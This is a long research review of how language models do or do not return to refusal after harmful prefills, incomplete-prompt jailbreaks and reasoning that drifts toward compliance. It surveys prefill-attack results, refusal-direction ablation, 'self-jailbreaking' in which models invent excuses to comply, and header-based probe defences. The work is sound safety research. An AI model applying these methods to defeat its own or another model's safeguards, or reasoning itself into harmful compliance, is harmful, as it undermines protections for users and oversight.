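Eighty tokens is only a short paragraph. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested deeper prefills, which required long harmful answers. Well-trained models rarely write these, so the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with everything and collected its answers to four standard sets of harmful requests: AdvBench, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI. The answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens.

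Zhang and colleagues gave each model a harmful request and the first d tokens of a harmful answer (a prefill of depth d), and the model continued from there. A program searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and counted the model as having refused if it found one. They repeated this at depths of up to 2,500 tokens, on models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek, gpt-oss and Claude families.

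On AdvBench, many of the models refused close to 100% of the requests without a prefill and fewer than 10% after a 25-token prefill. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% after 100 tokens. With longer prefills, it fell to between 0% and 15% on all four sets of requests.

Zhang and colleagues report that, at a prefill depth of 500 tokens, Google's Gemma-2-9B-it refused 0.4% of the time on AdvBench, 1.3% on HEx-PHI, and never on the other two sets. These rates are for models that received no intervention after the prefill. When the researchers inserted the assistant header again partway through the answer, most of the better-trained models refused at high rates.

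The contrast with C2-Eval is striking, since several models there corrected themselves in more than 80% of continuations after prefills of similar length. The two studies tested related models, but their methods differed in almost every respect:

| | Xu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the harmful text | Models in the Llama family | A GPT model fine-tuned to comply |
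| Prefill depth | 10 to 80 tokens | Up to 2,500 tokens |
| New text examined | 32 tokens | 50 tokens |
| What counted | Any correction, as judged by GPT-4o | A refusal phrase |

Zhang and colleagues examined more of each model's output and still found fewer refusals, so the length of text examined can't explain the gap. The scoring probably explains some of it, because GPT-4o could accept a warning as a correction, while the phrase search needed an explicit refusal. The prefills also differed. The fine-tuned GPT model's answers typically open by promising exhaustive detail, which sets up a long list of instructions. The answers in C2-Eval are shorter and often vaguer, so a change of direction fits more easily.

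If the wording of the prefill matters this much, refusal doesn't have one basin boundary at a fixed number of tokens. Depending on the wording, a 25-token opening can leave a model likely to return to refusal or almost certain to continue complying. Neither study varied the harmful text and the scoring separately, so how much each contributed to the gap is unknown.

### Refusals usually begin after the sentence ends

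Some points in a model's text suit a return to refusal better than others. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, studied where refusals appear. They used 210 harmful questions and open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters in the main tests. They removed the question mark from each question and added the first words of a reply, so the prompt stopped mid-sentence.

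Kim and colleagues call these added words an "attractor", though not in the dynamical systems sense. The words are part of the user's prompt, so they aren't strictly a prefill. The difference is small when the software leaves out the chat format's special tokens, because the model then receives one text with nothing to mark who is speaking.

Chat-format tokens can greatly change how often a model produces harmful content. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced some harmful content for 57.9% of the incomplete prompts without the chat format and for 18.2% with it. For Qwen3-4B, the chat format raised the figure from 32.6% to 65.5%. The rates measured with these prompts may therefore differ from those for true prefills, although the question of where in a sentence a model can turn back is the same.

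Kim and colleagues measure the delay with refusal distance, the number of tokens a model generates before a refusal phrase begins, assuming that those tokens are harmful. The count excludes the prefill. If a model continues a 25-token prefill with 18 tokens of instructions and then declines, the refusal distance is 18, and the refusal starts at the 44th token of the answer.

Kim and colleagues found that the models tended to finish the harmful sentence before refusing. When the prompt included an instruction not to end the sentence, the refusal distance increased substantially. This fits the idea that the end of a sentence gives the model an opportunity to switch to refusing, but it doesn't prove it on its own, because the instruction might also have delayed refusals simply by asking for more text.

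An intervention inside two small models provides better evidence. The researchers looked for "termination neurons", MLP units that become more active at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks. They then scaled these units' activity while the model wrote. Doubling it produced more immediate refusals and fewer harmful outputs than cutting it to a quarter. Quadrupling it produced fewer refusals again, along with unrelated text, so the method works only within a limited range. The result still suggests that making a sentence end sooner can make a refusal come sooner.

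The chance of returning to refusal, h, is then close to zero inside a sentence and jumps when the sentence ends. As a rough illustration, if each sentence is 25 tokens long and the model has a 10% chance of refusing after each one, a model that writes 50 tokens gets two opportunities and refuses 19% of the time. One that writes 500 tokens gets 20 opportunities and refuses 88% of the time.

The prefill experiments by Xu and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues cut the harmful answers after a fixed number of tokens, which usually leaves the model in the middle of a sentence. If that sentence and the next are both long, a 32-token continuation may contain only one sentence ending, which gives the model little chance to return to refusal. A fairer test would compare cuts at sentence endings with cuts in mid-sentence.

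Refusal distance can also mislead, because it is undefined for answers that never turn to refusal. If 10 answers out of 100 turn to refusal after five tokens and the other 90 comply to the end, the average refusal distance is only five, even though the model usually complies. Kim and colleagues saw a less extreme version of this in Qwen3-4B, where extra training shortened the refusal distance while harmful outputs became more common.

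### What counts as recovery

Short continuations miss late refusals, such as the extra corrections that Llama2-Chat and Vicuna made when they had 256 tokens. Even when the measured rate is very low, later refusals could add up. In the 50 tokens after a 500-token prefill, Gemma-2-9B-it refused about 0.4% of the time on average across the four sets of requests. If it kept refusing at that rate every 50 tokens for another 3,000 tokens, the length of a complete harmful answer, about 23% of its answers would eventually turn to refusal.

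Some evidence suggests that models don't return to refusal under the strongest attacks, even in long answers. Zhang and colleagues print two answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 kept complying after a prefill, one for 941 tokens and the other for more than 4,000. But two examples chosen to illustrate failure can't show how often models recover late. A set of complete answers at each prefill depth would show this.

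Searching for refusal phrases has a different weakness. A model can stop helping without saying so, by becoming vague, changing the subject or giving harmless advice instead of what the user wanted. Kim and colleagues note that Qwen3-4B tends to reinterpret a harmful request in a safe way rather than refuse it outright. Xu and colleagues give an example that a phrase search would record as a failure to refuse. An attacker manipulated Llama2-Chat with a string of nonsense characters and asked it for a way to drive someone to suicide. The answer opened with "Sure" but went on to explain how to support a person with suicidal thoughts.

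Whether a harmless answer that isn't a refusal should count as recovery depends on the purpose of the measurement. Such an answer gives the user no harmful instructions, which is what matters for safety, but it doesn't show that refusal is an attractor, because the text didn't return to refusal. If models often give harmless answers instead of refusing, the attractor may be safe behavior in general, with refusal only its most recognisable part. Qi and colleagues' measure counts any harmless continuation as a success, so it can't separate refusals from deflections.

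Late refusals cause more serious confusion. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the user asks how to steal fuel from a car, and the model names a method and then warns that stealing is illegal. GPT-4o counted this as a correction, which the researchers classify as delayed. The warning changes the tone of the answer but doesn't retract the method, and the model never declines to help. GPT-4o also judged only 32 tokens, too few to show whether the model would give more instructions after the warning.

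Kim and colleagues, by contrast, count an attack as successful in their main results if the answer contains any harmful content, even if a refusal follows. The same answer can therefore be a recovery in one study and a successful attack in another. Both classifications are reasonable, since the first depends on how the answer ends and the second on whether any of it is harmful.

The choice of judge can greatly change the measured rates. Kim and colleagues had four judges assess the same Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers to one type of incomplete prompt. The share judged harmful was 63.3% with Gemma-3-12B, 55.2% with a larger Llama model, 47.1% with human readers, and 18.1% with OpenAI's moderation tool. All four judges found more harm after incomplete prompts than after complete questions. Comparing rates from one judge within one study is therefore much more reliable than comparing rates between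 studies.

A model might also stop complying because the prefill doesn't resemble its own writing, which would distort the results. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this bias in C2-Eval, which uses text from Llama models to test every model. They suggest attacking each model beforehand to collect its own harmful answers, but they didn't do this because they wanted a benchmark that was ready to use.

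In Wang and colleagues' experiments with harmless either-or questions, whether a model returned to its usual answer depended mainly on whether the inserted text contradicted its preference. In all eight models they analysed, the odds of moving away from the inserted position were 6.5 to 32.4 times higher when that position differed from the model's usual choice than when it matched. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether the model said that the text was not its own. If harmful prefills work similarly, most recoveries are probably responses to the prefill's content, even when another model wrote it.

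Recovery may not be entirely specific to refusal. In the same experiments, when the researchers inserted reasoning in favour of the option that Claude Opus 4.5 normally rejects, the model moved back toward its usual choice, or at least hedged, in 48.6% of trials. Safety training would not obviously protect a preference between two kinds of video game, so some of the recovery after harmful prefills may come from a general tendency to return to a usual answer.

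### Recent Claude models

Most of these measurements come from small open models that are at least one generation old. For the newest commercial models, outsiders rely largely on system cards, the reports developers publish with a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes Mythos 5 as "somewhat more vulnerable" to prefill attacks than other recent Claude models. The two are versions of the same model, and Mythos 5 lacks the additional safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, so this finding is about the model itself.

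The vulnerability extends to prefills in which the model takes a misaligned action on its own initiative. Evaluators then check whether the model continues. Mythos 5 continued the misbehavior more readily than other recent Claude models in tests by both Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic considers the behavior neither entirely new nor actively dangerous.

On the same system card's broad measures of safety and alignment, Mythos 5 does about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 and better than most earlier Claude models. A model can thus behave better than its predecessors in ordinary use and still be worse at returning to refusal after a harmful opening. Mythos 5 also had the lowest rate of unnecessary refusals of any recent Claude model. A weaker general tendency to refuse could explain both this low rate and the worse recovery from harmful openings, but Anthropic doesn't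 draw that connection.

Tests with misaligned actions are hard to interpret because a model may realise that someone else wrote the earlier text. When Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 such transcripts and asked about the earlier messages, it said in 88% of cases that they were not its own. A model that stops may therefore be rejecting the action or disowning the transcript. The 88% figure has no control group, because the researchers had no transcripts in which Opus 4.5 had really behaved that badly. In a separate test with coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful work, so a model's denial doesn't always mean it has detected someone else's text.

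Outsiders can't check these findings with their own prefills because the newer Claude models no longer accept them. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* attributes the change to better instruction following, which has made prefills unnecessary for most of their former uses. The guide doesn't mention attacks, but it lists avoiding unnecessary refusals among those uses and states that Claude is now much better at judging when to refuse.

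The restriction covers only the last message. Developers can still insert made-up assistant answers earlier in a conversation, and older models still accept prefills. But a made-up earlier answer disturbs the model differently, because the model starts its next reply after a new assistant header instead of continuing mid-sentence. Recovery rates from tests with made-up earlier answers therefore can't replace the missing prefill results.

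According to an earlier guide from Anthropic, when Claude models still accepted prefills, they did not accept them with extended thinking, the setting in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Zhang and colleagues' results for Claude Sonnet 4 must therefore come from a model that continued the harmful opening without a chance to reason about the request first.

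## Whether larger models and reasoning models recover more

A larger model might recognise a harmful request more reliably and so turn back more often. It might also be better at continuing whatever opening it receives. Kwon tested several sizes from two model families with a single short prefill, a few words that agree to help, and searched the continuations for refusal phrases:

| Model | Parameters | Refused without a prefill | Refused after the prefill |
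|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 100% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 98% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 98% | 24% |
| Phi-3 | 3.8 billion | 100% | 0% |
| Phi-3 | 14 billion | 100% | 15% |

In both families, the largest model refused most often after the prefill. Kwon also used an automated rule to detect harmful step-by-step content. It flagged about half of the continuations from the smallest Qwen2.5 model but only 16% of those from the 7-billion-parameter one. At least 60% of the larger model's continuations therefore contained neither a recognised refusal nor flagged content. Some of these may be harmless deflections, and others may be harmful prose that the rule misses.

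The samples are small. The 14-billion-parameter model refused six of 40 requests, so sampling error alone could put its true refusal rate anywhere from about 7% to 29%. The wording of the prefill also matters at least as much as model size. When Kwon tried six affirmative openings, the refusal rate ranged from 0% to 37%, a wider range than between the smallest and largest models in the table.

### One weak push or the best of many

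Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, compared 50 models and found that larger models were generally no more robust than smaller ones in the same family. In one family of reasoning models, the larger ones were more vulnerable.

This is compatible with Kwon's result, because the two studies measured different things. Kwon applied one weak disturbance. Struppek and colleagues counted a model as failing on a request if any of 115 attempts produced seriously harmful content. Suppose that a model returns to refusal in 95% of attempts, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

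1 − 0.95^115 ≈ 99.7%

Even a model that recovers 99% of the time would fail on 69% of requests. Real attempts on the same request are not independent, so these figures are too high, but a model family could still improve greatly with size and have attack success rates close to 100% at every size. Struppek and colleagues also counted harmful content in a model's reasoning as a success for the attacker even if the final answer refused, so they counted some recoveries as failures.

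Another likely reason for the conflict is that training may differ between sizes in the same family, as it may have for the Qwen2 models on C2-Eval. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found that, among small models, two sophisticated attacks worked better on larger ones (correlations of 0.44 and 0.50 between size and attack success). It attributes this to larger models understanding the attacker's text better. But models trained on more data tended to give fewer harmful answers to plain harmful requests. The two attacks alter the user's prompt, so their results are only a rough guide to prefills.

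### What a clean test of size would need

A clean experiment would take base models of several sizes with the same architecture and pretraining data, train them all on the same safety examples, and repeat this with different numbers of examples. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that larger models weren't consistently more robust without explicit safety training, but they needed fewer examples to benefit from training against attacks. An experiment with only one amount of safety training could therefore find a large effect of size or none, depending on the amount.

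The requests, prefills, cut-off points, sampling settings and continuation length should be the same for every model. The same prefill doesn't quite disturb every model equally, though, since a passage that a small model might have written itself could be very improbable for a large one. A second version of the experiment could use each model's own harmful text.

The judge should read for meaning instead of searching for phrases. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared the wording of models' refusals and found an apology or expression of regret in 14% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 61% for Qwen3-32B. A phrase list that relied on apologies would find more refusals in the larger model even if both refused equally often. The wording barely differed between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, so this bias would affect some model families and not others.

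For each size, the researchers could then estimate q, the chance that the answer ends in refusal, at several prefill depths and report the depth at which it falls below 0.5. They would need about 300 requests per model to distinguish a recovery rate of 15% from one of 24% with reasonable reliability. None of the comparisons above meets all these conditions, and Kwon tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters, so the evidence that size itself helps is weak.

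### Reasoning can lead away from refusal

Reasoning models work through a request in a chain of thought before they write the answer, and special tokens separate the two. The chain of thought gives a model many more sentences in which to change course. If its reasoning starts badly, it can reconsider before it answers, but if it starts by noting that the request is illegal, it can also argue itself into helping.

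The second possibility is common. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) studied nine open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, all trained to reason about mathematics, science or code. They gave each model 313 harmful requests, with no prefill or disguise, and allowed 500 tokens for reasoning. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests before the reasoning training and to 60% to 95% afterwards.

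In 20% to 60% of the successful cases, the reasoning contained at least one sentence that excused the request. For example, the model might suppose that the user was a security professional or that the question was for a story. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. They used GPT-5 to find these sentences, after checking its labels against their own on 250 examples. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the model had also correctly reasoned that the request was harmful. The harmful answers without an excuse must have other causes.

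Yong and Bach tested whether the excuses have any effect by stopping the model after an excusing sentence and having it rewrite the sentence until it no longer made an excuse. They measured how far each version moved the hidden states along two directions, one for compliance and one for perceived harmfulness. Across 102 hand-checked cases, the excuses raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived harmfulness score by 2.9. The replacements changed neither score by more than 0.2. Steering the model toward perceived harmfulness after an excuse also brought back refusals, so the shift in the hidden states seems to affect the answer.

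These models recognised harm early in their reasoning, which seemed to favour refusal, but they then left that state without any outside push. That state is therefore not absorbing.

Yong and Bach retrained the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model with as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning mixed into its original training data, after which it refused more than 95% of harmful requests. About 37% of its safe answers followed reasoning that contained an excuse for complying, so at least seven in eight of the chains with an excuse ended safely. This resembles recovery from a disturbance that the model produced itself. However, a single excuse may be a much smaller disturbance than a harmful prefill, and Yong and Bach found that the retrained model was less inclined to comply in the first place.

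### Where the outcome settles

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, came close to measuring q sentence by sentence. They collected 1,946 harmful and borderline requests and had four open models each write five chains of thought per request and five answers per chain. A second model scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). Scores varied much less within a chain than between chains. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a chain was only 0.003, so the completed reasoning almost entirely determined how fully the model complied.

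They then looked for the point in the chain at which this happens. They kept the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, and each time let the model write the rest ten times. If every answer scored exactly 0 or 1, the standard deviation would be

√(q(1 − q))

This standard deviation is 0.5 on the basin boundary and zero when the outcome is certain. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose requests for which it was at least 0.43 before any reasoning (q between roughly 0.25 and 0.75) and at most 0.03 after a complete chain. This selection guaranteed that the variation would shrink, so the informative result is where in the chain it shrank.

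The first sentence of reasoning often settled the outcome in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that it had learned to imitate the larger model's reasoning. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 continuations. In a Qwen model also distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the same two sentences led to scores of 1.00 and 0.13. The opening sentence acts as a short prefill that the model writes itself, and the rest of the reasoning rarely reverses its effect.

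GPT-OSS-20B settled more gradually, so it had more time to recover. Its safety training included rewards for reasoning about safety rules, while the distilled models had mainly learned to copy another model's text. That could explain the difference, but so could size, since GPT-OSS-20B is more than twice as large. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that they can't separate the two explanations.

### The refusal cliff

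In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on hidden states from 256 examples to tell refusals from ordinary answers. It was over 95% accurate on new examples. They then ran it on every token from the start of the request to the end of the reasoning, and called the probability it output the "refusal score".

In models that often gave harmful answers, the score rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens, the fixed markers that close the reasoning. Safer models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, the drop shrank and the model refused more often.

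The model probably doesn't leave the basin of refusal at the cliff, because q stays the same on average from one token to the next. If each closing marker is almost certain to follow the previous one, q can hardly change while the model writes them. A model that is about to comply after the markers must therefore have been about to comply when it started writing them, while its refusal score was still high. Only ending the reasoning at that point, rather than continuing it, could change q much.

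So the refusal score probably measures something other than the chance of refusing. In the training examples, the refused requests came from a collection of harmful ones and the answered requests came from ordinary conversations, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise harmful topics. This reading fits the finding by Yamaguchi and colleagues that the outcome was often settled after one sentence in the distilled Llama model. Yin and colleagues also studied that model, but the two studies used different requests.

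Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention step. Disabling 3% of the heads brought harmful answers below 10%. Yamaguchi and colleagues tried the older method of ablating a single refusal direction in their four models. This made the models more compliant, but less reliably than in chat models without reasoning, and typically cut scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%.

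Yong and Bach found that perceived harmfulness falls while the model is still reasoning, whereas Yin and colleagues found that the refusal score stays high and level. Both may be right, because Yong and Bach measured the effect of particular sentences in one model, while Yin and colleagues averaged over whole reasoning chains of different lengths, which could easily hide brief dips.

### Recovery after longer stretches of harmful reasoning

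The most direct test of recovery at different reasoning lengths comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*. They ran three models on disguised harmful requests and collected chains of thought that a monitoring model flagged as unsafe. They then gave each model the first part of its own unsafe reasoning, let it continue, and counted how often the final answer was safe. These are the results before any training in recovery:

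| Reasoning kept | Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | Distilled Llama, 8 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 13.7% | 17.9% | 7.5% |
| 100 tokens | 16.8% | 15.4% | 4.7% |
| 250 tokens | 11.5% | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| 500 tokens | 8.4% | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| 750 tokens | 9.2% | 15.4% | 7.5% |
| All of it | 8.4% | 13.0% | 2.8% |

Recovery was rare at every length. Averaged over the three models, it fell from 13% after 50 tokens to 8% after the complete reasoning. The decline was uneven, though, and judging from the percentages, there were only a little over 100 chains per model. An unfamiliar writing style can't have affected the results, because each model continued its own text. The way the chains were selected probably lowered the rates, because the reasoning in them had already gone wrong on requests designed to mislead the model.

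After only 50 tokens, these models still had room for hundreds more tokens of reasoning, but they seldom used it to recover. The same models recovered in 40% to 88% of cases after reinforcement learning on their own unsafe reasoning. Extra reasoning seems to help mainly when a model has been trained to use it to recover.

Models also have trouble recovering from mistakes in mathematics. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cut Qwen3-4B's failed solutions to competition problems at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each point. In the solutions it plots, the model often reached the right answer from the early cuts, but its success rate then dropped sharply and stayed low. *Re²* (2026) found that the longer a model had followed a wrong line of reasoning, the further its accuracy fell below that of a fresh start. Models may therefore have trouble returning to refusal partly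 because of a general tendency to build on what they have already written.

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, tested six open reasoning models that accept images as well as text. A separate model scored the reasoning as it was written, and the software inserted a short reminder to think safely whenever the score fell too low. Inserting it within the first one to three steps was usually enough to redirect the whole answer. For one model, the share of successful attacks fell from 63% to 6%. This suggests that a few words early in the reasoning can still move the models back across the basin boundary, but it doesn't show that they return to refusal by themselves, because the reminder comes from outside.

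## What the model still recognises as harmful while it complies

Ghosal and colleagues found that a short external reminder can turn a reasoning model back toward refusal, so a model that has started to comply may still recognise that the request is harmful. Researchers therefore have to measure recognition separately from behaviour.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last of the template's special tokens, which come between the instruction and the answer. Hidden states at the end of the instruction clustered by whether the instruction was harmful, while those at the last special token clustered by whether the model would refuse or comply, so harmful instructions that the model went on to accept were grouped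 with harmless ones. Leaving out the special tokens made the models refuse harmful instructions much less often, which suggests that refusal partly forms at those tokens.

To separate the causal effects of harmfulness and refusal, Zhao and colleagues took harmless instructions and added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", and they conclude that this direction doesn't change the model's judgment. The first result is more convincing, because the refusal direction also promotes words like "No", so the answer could have stayed the same even if the judgment had changed.

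### What a prefill can't change

Kwon studied the same separation under a prefill, using a probe that reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Kwon trained the probe on harmful requests from AdvBench and ordinary instructions from Alpaca. With the short prefill from Kwon's size comparison, four small models complied with almost all the harmful requests. On the probe's scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), the requests they complied with averaged 0.91 to 0.98, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average was 0.975 for harmful requests it complied with, 0.966 for those it refused and 0.055 for harmless requests.

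The network's structure guarantees part of this result. Attention only uses information from the current and earlier positions, and the prefill comes after the prompt, so the hidden state at the prompt's last token is identical with or without the prefill. The prefill also left so few refusals that Kwon took the refused group from the run without a prefill. The two groups contain mostly the same requests, so their scores could hardly have differed.

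The structure doesn't guarantee high scores, so the probe result counts against the explanation that the models complied because they never detected the harm.

A weaker opening, which committed the model to less, gave a more informative comparison. The model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and complied with 29. In a random pair of one refused and one complied-with request, the refused one had the higher harm score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer. Request length and the number of alarming words did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The strength of the harm signal therefore seems to matter near the basin boundary, while a stronger opening overrides it. With only 70 requests, this is moderate evidence, and Kwon didn't hold their topic or severity constant.

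A model can also refuse requests that have low harm scores. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 59% of harmless requests that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, although the average harm score for these requests was about 0.23.

### How far to trust a harm probe

Kwon's probe gave harmful requests much lower scores when they were worded differently. Its average score was 0.97 on AdvBench requests but 0.49 on harmful requests from XSTest, a test set that pairs harmful requests with similar-sounding harmless ones. It still ranked harmful XSTest requests above harmless ones 79% of the time. When Kwon added a second source of harmful requests to the training data, the probe caught more harmful requests, but its false-alarm rate on harmless XSTest requests rose from 12% to 64%.

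Other probes have failed more badly. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the last layer of seven open models. A probe for Llama-3.1-8B was 99.5% accurate on requests from the collections it had trained on, but caught only 29% of the harmful requests in another collection, HarmBench. The researchers then made harmful requests harmless while keeping their grammar, for example by replacing "bomb" with "bread". The Llama probe still called most of the altered AdvBench requests harmful, and was right on only 21% of them. After a rewording that kept the harmless meaning, it was right 96% of the time. The probe had evidently learned a lot about how harmful requests are phrased.

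This weakness matters less for Kwon's main result than for any plan to use the probe as an alarm. The refused and complied-with requests came from the same collection, so phrasing can't explain how their scores compare. But phrasing could have raised both scores, and the probe would then overstate how clearly the model recognises the harm itself.

### Harm signals during the answer

These measurements all concern the request, but in *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) also looked at the answer, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from the first 32 answer tokens and studied three kinds of attack on the prompt. Giving the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal in the prompt but left the harmfulness signal intact. Rewriting the request persuasively did the reverse, and hiding it in code suppressed both.

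Once the model was writing its answer, both signals were strong for the persona and rewriting attacks and moderate for the code attack. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises what it is producing, but that the refusal signal comes too late to change the answer.

This claim may be slightly too strong. The researchers' harmfulness direction is the average difference between harmful and harmless answers, so a harmful answer should score high on it almost by definition. They also took each reading at the token where that group's signal peaked. The experiment shows that the hidden states carry information about harmful content, but it doesn't test whether an earlier signal would have made the model refuse.

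Single answer tokens are also hard to interpret because the reading can depend on which words are at that position. When Kwon projected the hidden state at the start of the answer onto the harm direction, the result was 2.80 without a prefill, 0.22 with the harmful prefill, and −0.82 with a prefill introducing a fun fact. The drop with the harmful prefill is therefore not enough to show that it erased the harm signal.

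### Starting a new turn in the middle of an answer

The assistant header avoids this problem because it always consists of the same tokens. It is also where models have learned to begin their refusals. Zhang and colleagues, who nearly eliminated refusals with prefills of up to 2,500 tokens, use the header in a defence they call Any-Depth Alignment.

The first version needs no training. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the software copies the unfinished answer and adds the assistant header to the end of the copy. In many chat formats, the added tokens include the marker that closes the previous turn, so the text looks as if one answer has ended and another is starting. The model then writes up to 20 tokens. If they contain a refusal, the software stops the original answer and returns the refusal to the user. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the original answer continues.

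With this check, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time, even after a 500-token harmful prefill. Without the check, it refused less than 25% of the time after a prefill of only 100 tokens.

The second version replaces the short continuation with a probe. The software still inserts the header, but it runs the network only once and reads the hidden state at one header token. A linear classifier then determines whether to stop the answer. To train it, Zhang and colleagues collected about 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations, cut each answer at 500 tokens and took a reading every 25 tokens, which gave 600,000 examples. The probe detected nearly 100% of the harmful prefills in every open model they tested, at depths of up to 2,500 tokens, five times the length of the longest answers in its training data. Outsiders can't run the probe on Claude because they can't read its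 hidden states.

The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B-it. The prefill column shows the range over four sets of harmful requests after a 500-token prefill. The next column shows false alarms on seven ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The last column shows false alarms on harmless XSTest requests. In the first row, the false alarms are the model's own refusals.

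| Method | Refused or stopped after harmful prefill | False alarms, ordinary benchmarks | False alarms, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0–1.3% | 0–1.5% | 14.0% |
| Asking the model if its answer was harmful | 95.0–99.2% | 0.1–3.4% | 20.6% |
| New header and short continuation | 79.2–93.6% | 0–0.6% | 6.2% |
| New header and probe | 99.7–100% | 0–1.8% | 0.4% |

In the second row, asking the model whether its answer was harmful worked at least as well as the header continuation on harmful prefills, although it caused more false alarms. So the header is not the only way to bring out the model's judgment. Zhang and colleagues found that the question worked poorly for reasoning models, which need to write at length before they reach a useful verdict.

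### Why the header gives a clearer reading

Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on the last token of the answer so far. In every model family, these were less accurate than the header probes, which exceeded 99.5% on validation data. In a two-dimensional map of Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states, harmful and harmless examples moved apart at the header as the answer grew longer, but became more mixed at the last answer token. The word "assistant" in the header often gave the best results. An inserted line break gave weaker results, so the header's advantage can't come only from being a fixed token.

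The model may gather relevant information at positions where it has to decide something. David and Fomin (2026) found something similar in *Prompted to Discriminate*, where they added a short instruction after the user's message and placed their probe at the end of that instruction. Telling the model to classify the message improved the probe's ranking of harmful above harmless messages by roughly three to four percentage points in a Llama and a Gemma model, on datasets left out of the probe's training data. The labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign". An irrelevant sentence didn't help in Llama and helped somewhat in Gemma. David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself, since a request to classify can make messages easier to separate for other reasons.

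The same caution applies to the header probe, because its harmful training answers came from the same fine-tuned GPT model as the harmful prefills, while its harmless ones came from other sources. The probe could therefore have learned to recognise that model's style as well as the harm. Testing it on harmless answers from the same fine-tuned model would show how much style contributes.

But style can't explain all of the probe's results. Zhang and colleagues also attacked models through the prompt, so that the models wrote the harmful answers themselves. Running the probe every 25 tokens cut the success rate of four such attacks on Gemma-2-9B-it from more than 50% to about 2%.

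Fine-tuning experiments give further evidence that a model can still recognise harm after it stops refusing. After 1,000 steps of training on ordinary instructions, the header probe still stopped more than 99% of Gemma's answers following 100-token harmful prefills. After training on harmful answers, which is meant to remove a model's safety behaviour, it still stopped about 90% of Gemma's answers and nearly all of Llama 2's. By contrast, when a version of Gemma that had learned to refuse partway through answers was trained on ordinary instructions, its refusal rate fell from 90% to 10% after only 50 steps.

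A DeepSeek reasoning model shows most clearly that a model can recognise harm without refusing. It often failed to refuse even after a new header, but the probe on that header still detected almost all the harmful prefills.

### A nudge is not a return

The header result does not prove that refusal is an attractor, because adding the header changes the state. On AdvBench, Gemma-2-9B-it refused in only 0.4% of cases soon after a request and 500 tokens of harmful answer. Adding the header to the same text raised that rate to 90.8%.

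The second number contributes almost nothing to q(s), the chance that the answer would end in refusal if left alone. That chance depends on the tokens the model is likely to produce next, and a new assistant header in the middle of its own answer isn't one of them. If the model produces the marker that ends its turn, the software normally stops there, so getting from s to s + H requires someone outside the model to insert H.

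The experiment still shows that a harmful prefill doesn't destroy the model's ability to refuse. Adding a handful of tokens that contain no argument against the request is enough to bring refusal back, so a small change in the text can move the model from far outside the basin of refusal to inside it.

One could also treat the model and the software as a single system. If the software inserts a header every 100 tokens and ends the answer at the first refusal, refusal is absorbing by design and the system has many chances to reach it. Refusal could easily be an attractor for this system without being one for the model alone.

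It is less clear what the model responds to after the header. The harmful request is still in the text, so the model may simply be refusing it again, as it would have at the start. It may also be judging the answer it has just read. The success against disguised prompts suggests that the answer affects at least the probe, because the harm in those cases is often more obvious in the answer than in the request. Pairing harmless requests with harmful answers, and harmful requests with harmless answers, would separate the two explanations.

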